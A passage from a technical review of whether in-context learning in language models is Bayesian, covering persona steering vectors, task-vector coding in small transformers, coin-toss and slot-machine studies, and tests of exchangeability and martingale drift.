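Yan and colleagues applied the idea to tasks. They gave small networks sequences that each came from one of three sources, such as three biased dice. The networks had to predict the next roll without a label identifying the die. Other networks did the same with three Markov chains, in which each token depends on the one before, or three linear regression problems.

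A task vector here is the average activation late in sequences from one task, minus the average over all tasks. Earlier in a sequence, when the task is still uncertain, the activation should be

(average at this position) + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + β₃θ₃ + (a vector for the current token)

with weights β that are never negative and sum to one. Because the researchers made the dice, they could compute the exact posterior probability of each one and compare it with the fitted weights. In a middle layer of the Markov-chain network, the weights accounted for 98% of the variance in the exact posterior. Random vectors of the same length accounted for 16%. A clustering method that never saw the task labels recovered essentially the same task vectors, so the researchers' labels did not create the pattern.

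To test whether the network uses these weights, Yan and colleagues replaced them with a random mixture, such as 50% of one task, 30% of another and 20% of the third, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. They compared the output with the correct prediction for that mixture, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The intervention reduced the divergence from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. For regression, the typical error fell from 2.8 to 1.1.

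Two comparisons strengthen the Markov-chain result. Predicting from only the most probable task in each mixture gave a divergence of 0.09, so the network does better than it could by using only one task. Swapping two of the three vectors, which leaves them in the same plane, gave 0.14. The network's output therefore depends on which vector goes with which task.

The experiment also counts against log-odds coding in these networks. A quarter of the way along a line from a point representing a belief of 0.018 to one representing 0.982, the belief should be about 0.26 under probability coding but about 0.12 under log-odds coding. If the networks had used log-odds coding, the overwritten weights would have produced the wrong mixtures everywhere except near the corners and the centre.

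### Why later layers blur the contrast

Every language model uses log-odds coding for its answer at its last layer, whatever form the belief took earlier. The log-odds between two answers equal the difference between their token scores. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) points out that the log-odds are therefore exactly linear in the final activation, even though neither answer's log-probability is.

A network with probability coding in its middle layers must therefore take a logarithm before the output. Yan and colleagues prove that two further transformer blocks can do this. One mixes the tasks' predictions in proportion to the weights, and the other approximates the logarithm of each mixed probability. They do not prove that training finds such blocks. A researcher who studies only the late layers would find log-odds coding of the answer and could mistake it for log-odds coding of the belief.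 This mistake is especially easy to make with the persona questions, because the experiments set the belief equal to the answer probability.

The changeover is visible in the six-layer Markov-chain network. Yan and colleagues found that the task's identity accounted for about 70% of the otherwise unexplained variation in the activations at its peak in the middle layers, and 42% in the last layer. The share accounted for by the network's output scores rose from about 5% to 86%.

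Llama 3.1 8B shows something similar on the persona questions. After many psychopathic demonstrations, the activations for twelve new questions converge at layer 12, where Bigelow and colleagues steered. By the last layer, the activations have separated according to whether a psychopath would answer Yes or No.

A middle layer can also fit neither code. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026), networks infer a hidden cause from one or two observations. Two observations that agree should give twice the log-odds of one, but after the attention step the activation encodes only which cause the evidence favours. Later components amplify this signal to the correct log-odds. In a context held out of training, the log-odds were correct after one observation but too small after two. If large models work this way, a vector added before the amplification could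 change which concept the model favours without a fixed effect on the strength of that preference.

### An experiment to separate the codes

Researchers could distinguish log-odds coding from probability coding with a modest extension of the persona grid. They would prepare prompts that produce unsteered beliefs from 0.02 to 0.98 by varying the number of demonstrations and including some that contradict the persona. At one middle layer, they would then add the same small vector to raise low beliefs and subtract it to lower high ones, so that no belief reaches 0 or 1. They should steer only the final token, since steering the whole prompt could change how the model processes the demonstrations.

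Plotting the size of the change in log-odds against the starting belief for each prompt would help distinguish log-odds coding from probability coding. The plot should be flat if the activations encode log-odds and U-shaped if they encode probability, with changes of about 2.6 at the two ends and 0.85 in the middle for the push in the table. Repeating the test at each layer would show where the model takes a logarithm, because a U in the middle layers should flatten towards the output.

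The vector might contain a preference for Yes or No, so the answers should be balanced or, better still, the prompt should assign them arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". The procedure should first be tested on Yan and colleagues' small networks, where it should produce a U because the overwriting experiment already supports probability coding. The points may form neither a line nor a U, because Braun found that one vector often moves different questions in opposite directions, which neither code predicts.

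Researchers could test whether activations encode log-odds or probability without steering, by adding more demonstrations after the model has adopted the persona. In the worked example, going from 64 to 256 demonstrations raises the log-odds from 4 to 12 but the probability only from 0.982 to 0.999994. The activation should therefore move much further in the persona's direction if it encodes log-odds, but barely move if it encodes probability.

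### Persona weights in Llama

Yan and colleagues looked for probability coding in Llama 3.1 8B using statements from the persona question sets. Each prompt listed N statements by one persona and ended with the line "Another statement about myself:". They built vectors for psychopathy, interest in science and agreeableness from prompts with 128 statements each, and fitted the activation at the end of other prompts as a weighted average of the three vectors. The table gives the results for psychopathic statements at layer 6.

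| Statements (N) | Weight on psychopathy | Share of variation the weights explain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| 128 | 0.95 | 0.72 |

The weight rises as a posterior probability would, but it starts at one third for an empty prompt whatever the model's prior is, because the method subtracts the average over the three personas and makes the weights sum to one. A chat model's actual prior is surely much lower for psychopathy than for agreeableness.

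The end of the curve is also suspect. In log-odds, the weight gains 1.69 over the first 64 statements and 1.95 over the next 64, whereas the discount in the belief dynamics model implies that later statements add less. The larger late gain is more likely to come from how the vectors were made than from a late burst of evidence. They came from prompts with 128 statements, so activations at that length match them best. The weights describe shorter prompts poorly, explaining only 5% of the variation after four statements.

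Yan and colleagues also mixed psychopathic and scientific statements in prompts of 32. The psychopathy weight rose almost linearly with the share of psychopathic statements (r = 0.985). This looks more like an average of the prompt's contents than the belief of an ideal reasoner who assumes that one persona wrote everything, unless each statement is weak evidence. If each statement multiplied the odds for its persona by 1.5, 24 psychopathic statements and 8 scientific ones would put that reasoner's odds for psychopathy at over 600 to 1. But 32 purely psychopathic statements probably give a weight of only about two thirds, and evidence that weak would also make the posterior rise almost linearly.

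With the original questions and Yes or No answers, but five personas instead of three, the weight on the demonstrated persona rose from 0.20 to about 0.7 and correlated at 0.92 with the log-odds of the matching answer. So activations and answers change together, but this doesn't show whether the activations encode a probability or its log-odds, because the two always correlate strongly. In the worked example, their correlation is 0.95 at the nine prompt lengths Yan and colleagues used.

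These results do not test causation in Llama. Yan and colleagues steered the small networks along persona vectors, but they acknowledge that they did not do the same with a pretrained model.

### Tasks outside the known set

A weighted average of known task vectors can't represent every new task. Three task vectors lie in a plane, so two numbers describe any weighted average of them, but the probabilities of a six-sided die can vary in five independent ways. Yan and colleagues prove more generally that if a network predicts well across many more kinds of variation than its task vectors span, its activations must move outside that span.

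The proof doesn't establish the direction. In the networks trained on three common tasks and many rare ones, the activations on unfamiliar tasks were nearly at right angles to the common tasks' vectors.

One experiment tested whether the two sets of directions have different functions by suppressing each in turn and measuring how much of the benefit of reading the context the network lost. In the Markov-chain network, suppressing the task-vector directions removed 132% of the benefit on common tasks, making predictions worse than with no context, but only 13% on unfamiliar ones. Suppressing the other directions removed 2% of the benefit on common tasks and almost 100% on unfamiliar ones.

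The directions for unfamiliar tasks contain running statistics of the sequence. For dice, the network needs something like

probability of a face = (times it has come up + 1) / (rolls so far + 6)

After ten rolls with four sixes, this formula gives a probability of 5/16, or 0.31, for another six. The formula is Bayesian, because it is the correct prediction for an observer who initially considers every possible die equally likely. So these results don't refute Bayesian accounts in general, but they do limit accounts in which the model only chooses among concepts it already has.

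Pretrained models show the same separation on word tasks. Familiar tasks included translating English to French and giving antonyms, and unfamiliar ones included answering with the first letter of the input or doubling the word. In all twelve models tested, the largest of five weights identified the right familiar task at about chance after one demonstration and at least 97% of the time after four. On unfamiliar tasks, the activations were mostly outside the task-vector subspace in eleven of the twelve models, though Qwen2.5-7B still got 33 to 73% of the answers right.

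The flipped sentiment labels in the persona grid may belong with the unfamiliar tasks, since few texts use "positive" to mean something else. The belief dynamics model still fits them well, so a good fit doesn't establish that the language model recognised a concept from its training.

### Beliefs about several related concepts

With more than two concepts, steering may not shift log-odds by a constant amount, even if log-odds coding is right. Suppose a steering vector multiplies the probability of a psychopath persona by e², that of a similar narcissist persona by e, and that of the ordinary assistant by 1/e, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The model's initial belief in the psychopath is 0.3. If the assistant has 0.5 and the narcissist 0.2, steering adds 1.96 to the log-odds of the psychopath against everything else. If the assistant has 0.2 and the narcissist 0.5, it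 adds 1.28, because the vector also strengthens the most likely alternative.

So the effect of a vector should depend on how similar the rivals are to the target. *Stories in Space*, whose researchers include Bigelow and two colleagues from the persona work, measures these similarities for six emotions: happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B short stories one sentence at a time and asked it after each sentence to rate how strongly each emotion applied, from 0 to 10. They then averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. In one story, happiness drops when a boy falls into a hole and recovers when he frees some trapped creatures.

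They then trained linear probes to predict these ratings from activations recorded while the model read only the story. The typical error on new stories was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations therefore carry information about the story's emotions even when the prompt doesn't ask about them.

The ratings don't show how the model encodes probabilities. A rating of 5 could mean the story is moderately sad, or that the model can't tell whether it is sad. The raw probe predictions were systematically off until the researchers corrected them with a fitted increasing curve. This error might mean the ratings are not linear in the activations, but the penalty used to train the probes can cause a similar bias.

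To find out which emotions are close to one another, the researchers compressed the ratings into a two-dimensional map and did the same for the activations. Distances between emotions on the two maps correlated at 0.92. Distances on the ratings map also correlated at 0.93 with those from a 1977 study in which people rated emotion words by how pleasant and how arousing they are.

A steering vector for sadness also raised anger and lowered happiness, and the distance between two emotions on the map predicted how much steering for one would change the other (r = 0.65). The relationship was weaker for story genres (r = 0.42), and for an arbitrary set of concepts such as animals and magic, the map did not predict the effects of steering. A correlation of 0.65 leaves more than half the variance unexplained, but it is enough to show that the directions for emotions overlap in a partly predictable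 way. This contradicts the assumption, used to derive a·m, that the directions of different concepts barely overlap.

### Vectors that steer badly

In the same experiments, probes identified emotions accurately, but adding a probe's weights as a steering vector at a single layer hardly changed the ratings. Probes at later layers showed that the change in activations disappeared within a few layers. Steering about seven consecutive layers made it last to the output. Vectors made by subtracting average activations changed the ratings even when added at a single layer.

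The researchers conclude that later layers corrected the intervention. Since layers add to the activation without overwriting it, a later layer would have to write something that cancels the vector. Another possibility is that the vector remains but no longer has any effect, because later layers represent the emotion in a different direction. Measuring how much of the original vector is left at each layer would distinguish these explanations. Both pose some difficulty for the derivation of a·m, which assumes that the direction that best reads a concept is also the one that steers it. Here, the direction that reads the emotion well does not steer it well from a single layer, while a different direction does.

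The other puzzle, which Bigelow and colleagues do not explain, is that the psychopathy vectors they computed with demonstrations in the prompt steered less well than the zero-shot vector when scaled to the same length. The vectors became much longer after the first demonstration and then grew slowly in most layers. Once rescaled, they steered slightly better as the number of demonstrations increased, but remained weaker than the zero-shot vector.

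One possible explanation for the vector's extra length and weaker effect is that the contrast no longer isolates the persona. Both prompts in a pair contain the same demonstrations and differ only in the last answer, so after a few psychopathic answers, the difference between them also reflects whether that last answer breaks the pattern. Suppose the persona contributes 1 unit to the vector and the broken pattern contributes 2 units at right angles to it. The vector's length is then 2.24, and rescaling it to 1 leaves only 0.45 units of persona.

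Probability coding suggests a different cause. When the model is already almost certain of the persona, one more answer can hardly change its belief, so the contrast contains little information about the persona. This explanation predicts that the vectors get worse with longer prompts, but they get slightly better. Comparing whole prompts would be more informative, with 128 statements by a psychopath in one and 128 by someone else in the other. Yan and colleagues have already built such vectors for Llama, and steering with them would also provide the causal test missing from their persona experiment.

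## Whether the updating is really Bayesian

Calling in-context learning Bayesian can mean that a model's behaviour fits a formula derived from Bayes' rule, that its behaviour obeys the constraints of Bayesian updating, or that the network computes posterior probabilities. The high correlations in the persona grid support the first claim. The other two are stronger and need other evidence.

### Fit, constraints and computation

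Bigelow and colleagues refer to the levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr described in 1982. The computational level covers what problem a system solves and what the right answer would be. The algorithmic level covers the steps it takes, and the implementation level covers the hardware, such as neurons or weights. Obeying the constraints of Bayesian updating belongs to the computational level, and computing posteriors belongs to the algorithmic level. A good fit describes only behaviour, so it doesn't establish whether the system does either.

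A program could fit the formula without satisfying the constraints. Suppose it measures the prompt's length and checks only the last demonstration to see which persona it fits. On prompts made up entirely of psychopathic answers, it could reproduce the belief dynamics curve exactly. But a single non-psychopathic answer at the end would reverse its belief, even after a hundred psychopathic ones.

A program could also satisfy the constraints without computing a posterior. To estimate the probability that the next coin toss lands heads, it could add 1 to the number of heads so far and divide by the number of tosses plus 2. A Bayesian who initially considers every bias equally likely makes exactly these predictions, but the program stores only two counts and never assigns a probability to any bias.

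This example is a case of a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti, which Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) use to define their question in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* If a predictor gives a sequence the same probability in every order, however long the sequence is, then under mild conditions its predictions match those of some Bayesian model. Behavioural tests can therefore show that a model acts like a Bayesian, but not that it computes posteriors. The best evidence on computation comes from small transformers whose activations carry the exact posterior weights. For large models, Bigelow and colleagues do not settle what the mechanism is, but ask whether it resembles a known approximation, such as Monte Carlo sampling.

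### The order of the demonstrations

If demonstrations are independent given the concept, Bayes' rule multiplies the same factors in any order, so reordering them should not change the posterior. Statisticians call such data exchangeable. Researchers can test whether a model behaves this way by shuffling the demonstrations in a prompt, asking the same question again and comparing the log-odds. Order had a large effect on the small networks of Xie and colleagues with four demonstrations, though Bertsch and colleagues found that it matters less in long prompts.

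The persona grid can't show order effects because it averages over randomly drawn prompts. Bigelow and colleagues' model fits averages better than it fits results from single prompts. They compare this with findings about people, whose individual judgments may be poor even when a crowd's average is close to optimal. If the comparison holds, the average response could follow Bayes' rule even if no response to a single prompt does.

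### Conflicting demonstrations

Evidence against a persona should offset evidence for it. If matching and conflicting answers are equally informative, adding one of each should leave the log-odds unchanged. If they aren't, a researcher can measure the effect of each kind alone and predict their combined effect. For example, if a psychopath gives the matching answer 95% of the time and everyone else gives it 20% of the time, a matching answer adds 1.56 to the log-odds and a conflicting one subtracts 2.77.

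In the main persona experiments, every demonstration fits the target persona. Bigelow and colleagues assume a likelihood that counts mismatches, but they never tested it on a prompt that mixed matching and mismatching answers. This matters because the discount has no obvious meaning for such prompts.

The table shows several ways to apply the discount in the running example (b = −4, γ = 1, α = 0.5), for a prompt with 20 matching and 5 conflicting demonstrations. They all give the same curve when every demonstration matches.

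| What the discount applies to | Log Bayes factor | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| All 25 demonstrations together | 15/√25 = 3.00 | 0.27 |
| The surplus of 15 matching ones | √15 = 3.87 | 0.47 |
| Matching and conflicting ones separately | √20 − √5 = 2.24 | 0.15 |
| Each one's position, conflicting ones last | 3.94 | 0.49 |
| Each one's position, conflicting ones first | 0.53 | 0.03 |

In their appendix, Bigelow and colleagues multiply the surplus by γN^(−α), where N is the total number of demonstrations, so their official prediction is 0.27. But the derivation of the discount gives no reason to prefer this version.

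The official version also breaks the rule that equal and opposite evidence cancels. After 16 matching demonstrations, belief is 0.50. Adding ten matching and ten conflicting demonstrations leaves the surplus of matching ones at 16 but raises N to 36, so the log Bayes factor falls from 4 to 2.67 and belief falls to 0.21. An ideal learner who considered matching and conflicting answers equally informative would still be at 0.50.

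The closest existing evidence is Yan and colleagues' experiment, which mixed psychopathic and scientific statements. However, an interest in science doesn't contradict psychopathy, so the experiment tested competing personas rather than conflicting answers.

### Predictions that drift

A Bayesian can't expect to change their mind in a particular direction, because if they did, they should already have changed it. After three heads in four tosses, the counting program gives heads a probability of 4/6, or 2/3. Another head would raise this to 5/7, and a tail would lower it to 4/7. The average of these two possible predictions, weighted by the program's current probabilities for heads and tails, is (2/3)(5/7) + (1/3)(4/7) = 2/3, the same as its current prediction.

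If a model's updating is Bayesian, its predictions should have the martingale property, meaning that they don't change on average when the model continues from its own samples, since those samples contain no outside information. Researchers can test this by generating many such continuations and checking whether the predictions shift on average. Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug trial in which a company asks a model to fill in results for 50 patients the company has yet to treat. If the predictions drift, the drug's estimated benefit depends on which of the missing patients the model fills in first.

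Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. In the simplest experiment, the prompt contained 50 draws of 0 or 1, where the true probability of a 1 was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The models then continued the sequence for 25 or 100 draws. The researchers compared the drift and the correlations between draws with the range that chance would produce in a Bayesian reference model.

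Over 25 draws, most models stayed within this range, and GPT-4 was the main exception. Over 100 draws, models left it more often. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the setting shown in the main results, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were written descriptions of patients with or without a symptom and a disease. Falck and colleagues conclude that these results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

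The failures over long continuations are weaker evidence than the others because, as Falck and colleagues note, a model could update correctly while it stays on the task and still fail this test by drifting off it. If a model has a 1% chance of abandoning the task at each draw, perhaps because it treats the list as finished, it will have done so in 22% of continuations after 25 draws and in 63% after 100. The failures on the bell curve and the patient descriptions are harder to dismiss because those continuations were only half as long as the data.

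We can show without running a model that the belief dynamics formula fails the test. In the running example, belief before any demonstrations is 0.018. One matching answer would raise it to 0.047, and one conflicting answer would lower it to 0.0067. Every version of the discount gives these values after a single demonstration. Because the theory equates the answer probability with the belief, the model gives the matching answer only 1.8% of the time. Its average belief after one answer of its own is therefore 0.0074, less than half the initial 0.018.

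A Bayesian who allows for slips doesn't have this problem. If each answer changes the log-odds by 1, the slip rate is 0.27, and this Bayesian expects a matching answer 28% of the time even though the psychopath persona is improbable. The average belief then stays at 0.018, as Bayesian updating requires. A language model that followed the fitted formula exactly would violate this requirement. A small experiment could test whether real models violate it by having a model answer twenty persona questions in a row, keeping its answers in the prompt, and measuring whether the average probability of the matching answer falls.

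### Coin tosses with a known right answer

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) used coin tosses in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* because the correct posterior can be calculated for coins, whereas nobody knows what it is for personas. They asked small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to predict a toss, using 50 different wordings of the request. Before seeing any tosses, every model favoured heads. Telling a base model that the coin was biased hardly helped, since it generally still gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80%. Showing it tosses worked much better. Three tosses noticeably improved the predictions, although even after 100 they didn't fully match the coin's actual probabilities.

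Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models broadly follow Bayesian updates and that most of the error comes from poor priors. They say explicitly that this describes the models' predictions, and that they are not claiming the models themselves are Bayesian.

The paper's test with conflicting evidence makes the conclusion look too strong. The prompt contained 50 tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, followed by 50 tosses of one that lands heads 25% of the time. Ordinary Bayesian updating for a single coin didn't match the models' predictions, but a version with forgetting matched them much better, in some cases almost perfectly. In this version, each new toss multiplies the weight of every earlier toss by a fraction g, so the whole record never counts for more than 1/(1 − g) tosses.

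| Model | Fitted g | Most tosses the record can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.91 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 0.31 | 1.4 |

The lower values amount to forgetting almost everything, though Gupta and colleagues call this a slight discount. They also make order matter a great deal. With g = 0.47 and a uniform prior, the probability of heads is 0.19 after two heads followed by two tails, and 0.81 after the reverse order. Equal weighting gives 0.50 in both cases.

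Forgetting can be rational. This coin did change halfway through, and a Bayesian who suspected that it might would also give recent tosses more weight. The result counts against Bayesian updating for a fixed coin, which is the kind the persona theory assumes. Li and colleagues found that much larger models also gave old tosses less weight than new ones, so forgetting isn't confined to small or older models.

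The forgetting can't be the same as the persona discount, though. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is the main model in the persona experiments, where its belief keeps rising over dozens of demonstrations. If it forgot evidence about personas as quickly as it forgets evidence about coins, 128 demonstrations would carry no more weight than two. How a model discounts evidence seems to depend on the task, so it is risky to treat α as a fixed limit on how well the model can learn.

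In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, showing them 100 tosses one message at a time. The smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to one half. The larger models told biased coins apart more clearly, but their predictions were often too close to 0 or 1. Putting all the tosses in one message changed the predictions, especially in the smallest models, although the evidence was identical.

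Another of their tests bears on the theory's central formula, in which the answer depends on the belief in each concept. The models read 50 film ratings by a user of one of four types, then estimated the user's type and predicted the rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. The models were bound to fall somewhat short of the Bayesian reference, since they saw only average ratings for each type while the reference used the full distributions. Still, a model's stated belief about a concept may differ from the belief it uses to answer.

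### Good news counts for more

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, looked for a different departure from even-handed updating. Claude 1.2 played slot machines in four imaginary casinos, 24 times in each. Each casino had two machines, which paid either half a dollar or nothing, and the prompt listed the results so far. The researchers then fitted a standard model of human learning to its choices:

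new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

They estimated separate learning rates of 0.86 for rewards that were better than expected and 0.08 for rewards that were worse. Suppose the model's estimate of a machine's value is $0.25. A win would raise it to $0.465, while a loss would lower it only to $0.23. If the machine pays out half the time, the average estimate after one play is about $0.35, when it should still be $0.25. Seven other models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, also updated asymmetrically.

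When the prompt also reported what the unchosen machine would have paid, the model learned more from that machine's bad results than from its good ones, which favours the choice already made. The asymmetry disappeared when the prompt said that someone else had played.

Conflicting demonstrations might likewise count for less once a model has adopted a persona. If each one counted a tenth as much as a matching one, roughly the ratio of the two learning rates, the official prediction for 20 matching and 5 conflicting demonstrations would rise from 0.27 to about 0.48. The demonstrations also appear as the assistant's own earlier replies, and attributing them to someone else might change their effect.

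But the slot machine results don't show that the models' beliefs are irrational. Schubert and colleagues trained small transformers to earn as much as possible in the same games, which should produce nearly Bayes-optimal play, and found the same asymmetries. A player who wants money has less reason than a statistician to estimate the worse machine's payoff accurately. The learning rates are also estimated only from choices, so a tendency to stick with a winning machine could look like asymmetric learning even if the beliefs were unbiased. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that some other process might explain the pattern.

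### The defence from rational analysis

Some defenders of the theory accept departures from an ideal Bayesian. Rational analysis, an approach from cognitive science, explains behaviour as the best a learner can do given its task and its limits. Wurgaft and colleagues apply it to whether their small networks memorise the training tasks or learn a general method. They assume that training is inefficient, which gives the discount, and that networks are biased towards simple solutions.

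They measured the simplicity of each strategy by compressing the code and data it needs and taking the size of the smallest resulting file. Memorising requires storing every training task, so it becomes more complex as the number of tasks grows, but it predicts the training data better than the general method. The theory therefore implies that a network will often begin with the general method and switch to memorising once the gain in accuracy outweighs the extra complexity. Real networks do this, which had puzzled researchers because the switch makes the networks worse at new tasks.

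The formula has only three fitted constants, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimated from checkpoints of 11 training runs. It predicted the networks' outputs both under the conditions used for the fit and under others. Across 72 sets of runs with different network widths, context lengths and task sizes, it explained on average 97% of the variance in regression tasks, and its predictions for urns had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the networks' outputs. It also predicted that the switch would come disproportionately later as the number of tasks grew. This held for most of the range they tested, but not for the last two switches.

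They argue that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions. The general method is optimal for the wider distribution that the training tasks came from, and a learner that favours simplicity can be right to choose it. Other researchers had called this method non-Bayesian because memorising is optimal for the tasks a network was trained on.

That defence could apply to too many predictors. By de Finetti's theorem, any predictor that ignores order is Bayesian for some prior, so a theorist who chooses the prior after seeing the predictions can almost always make a Bayesian account fit. Wurgaft and colleagues avoid this problem in their own experiments because they built the tasks. The training data determine what each strategy predicts, and the compressed files provide an estimate of complexity that doesn't come from the network's behaviour.

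### Whether the discount explains or absorbs

The persona theory uses the discount without these safeguards, since all its constants, including the prior, are fitted to the answers it is supposed to explain. A larger α or a smaller γ can fit a model that learns more slowly than an ideal Bayesian, and a larger γ can fit one that learns too quickly, as the larger models in the coin experiments did. When the demonstrations all agree, the main pattern the formula rules out is each demonstration adding more to the log-odds than the one before.

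Falck and colleagues' work shows how a discount could hide a failure. They also measured how quickly a model's uncertainty about a coin shrinks as it sees more tosses. In Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, it shrank at a slower rate than in a Bayesian model. Counting every toss as a fixed fraction of a toss, as Arora and colleagues' coefficient K does, can't account for this, because it makes the uncertainty larger without changing the rate at which it falls. A discount of N^(−α) does change the rate, so it could fit the results. But it would fit them because α can be chosen to match the data, and it wouldn't explain why these two models differ from Mistral 7B, which came closer to the Bayesian rate.

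A discount can still be a real explanation if something other than the learning curve determines its value. If it reflects a limit of the learner, one model should have about the same α for every persona. If it reflects overlap between demonstrations, α should fall when the statements are more varied. If it comes from the mixture of personas inside c', the updating could be perfectly Bayesian, in which case the order of the demonstrations shouldn't matter.

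The most direct test would fit the four constants to prompts in which every demonstration matches, then use the same constants to predict the model's answers when some demonstrations conflict. With the constants of the running example, 20 matching and 5 conflicting demonstrations should give a belief of 0.27 in any order. If fitting the answers required a new α for mixed prompts, or a different α for each order, the discount would only measure how far the model departs from Bayes' rule.
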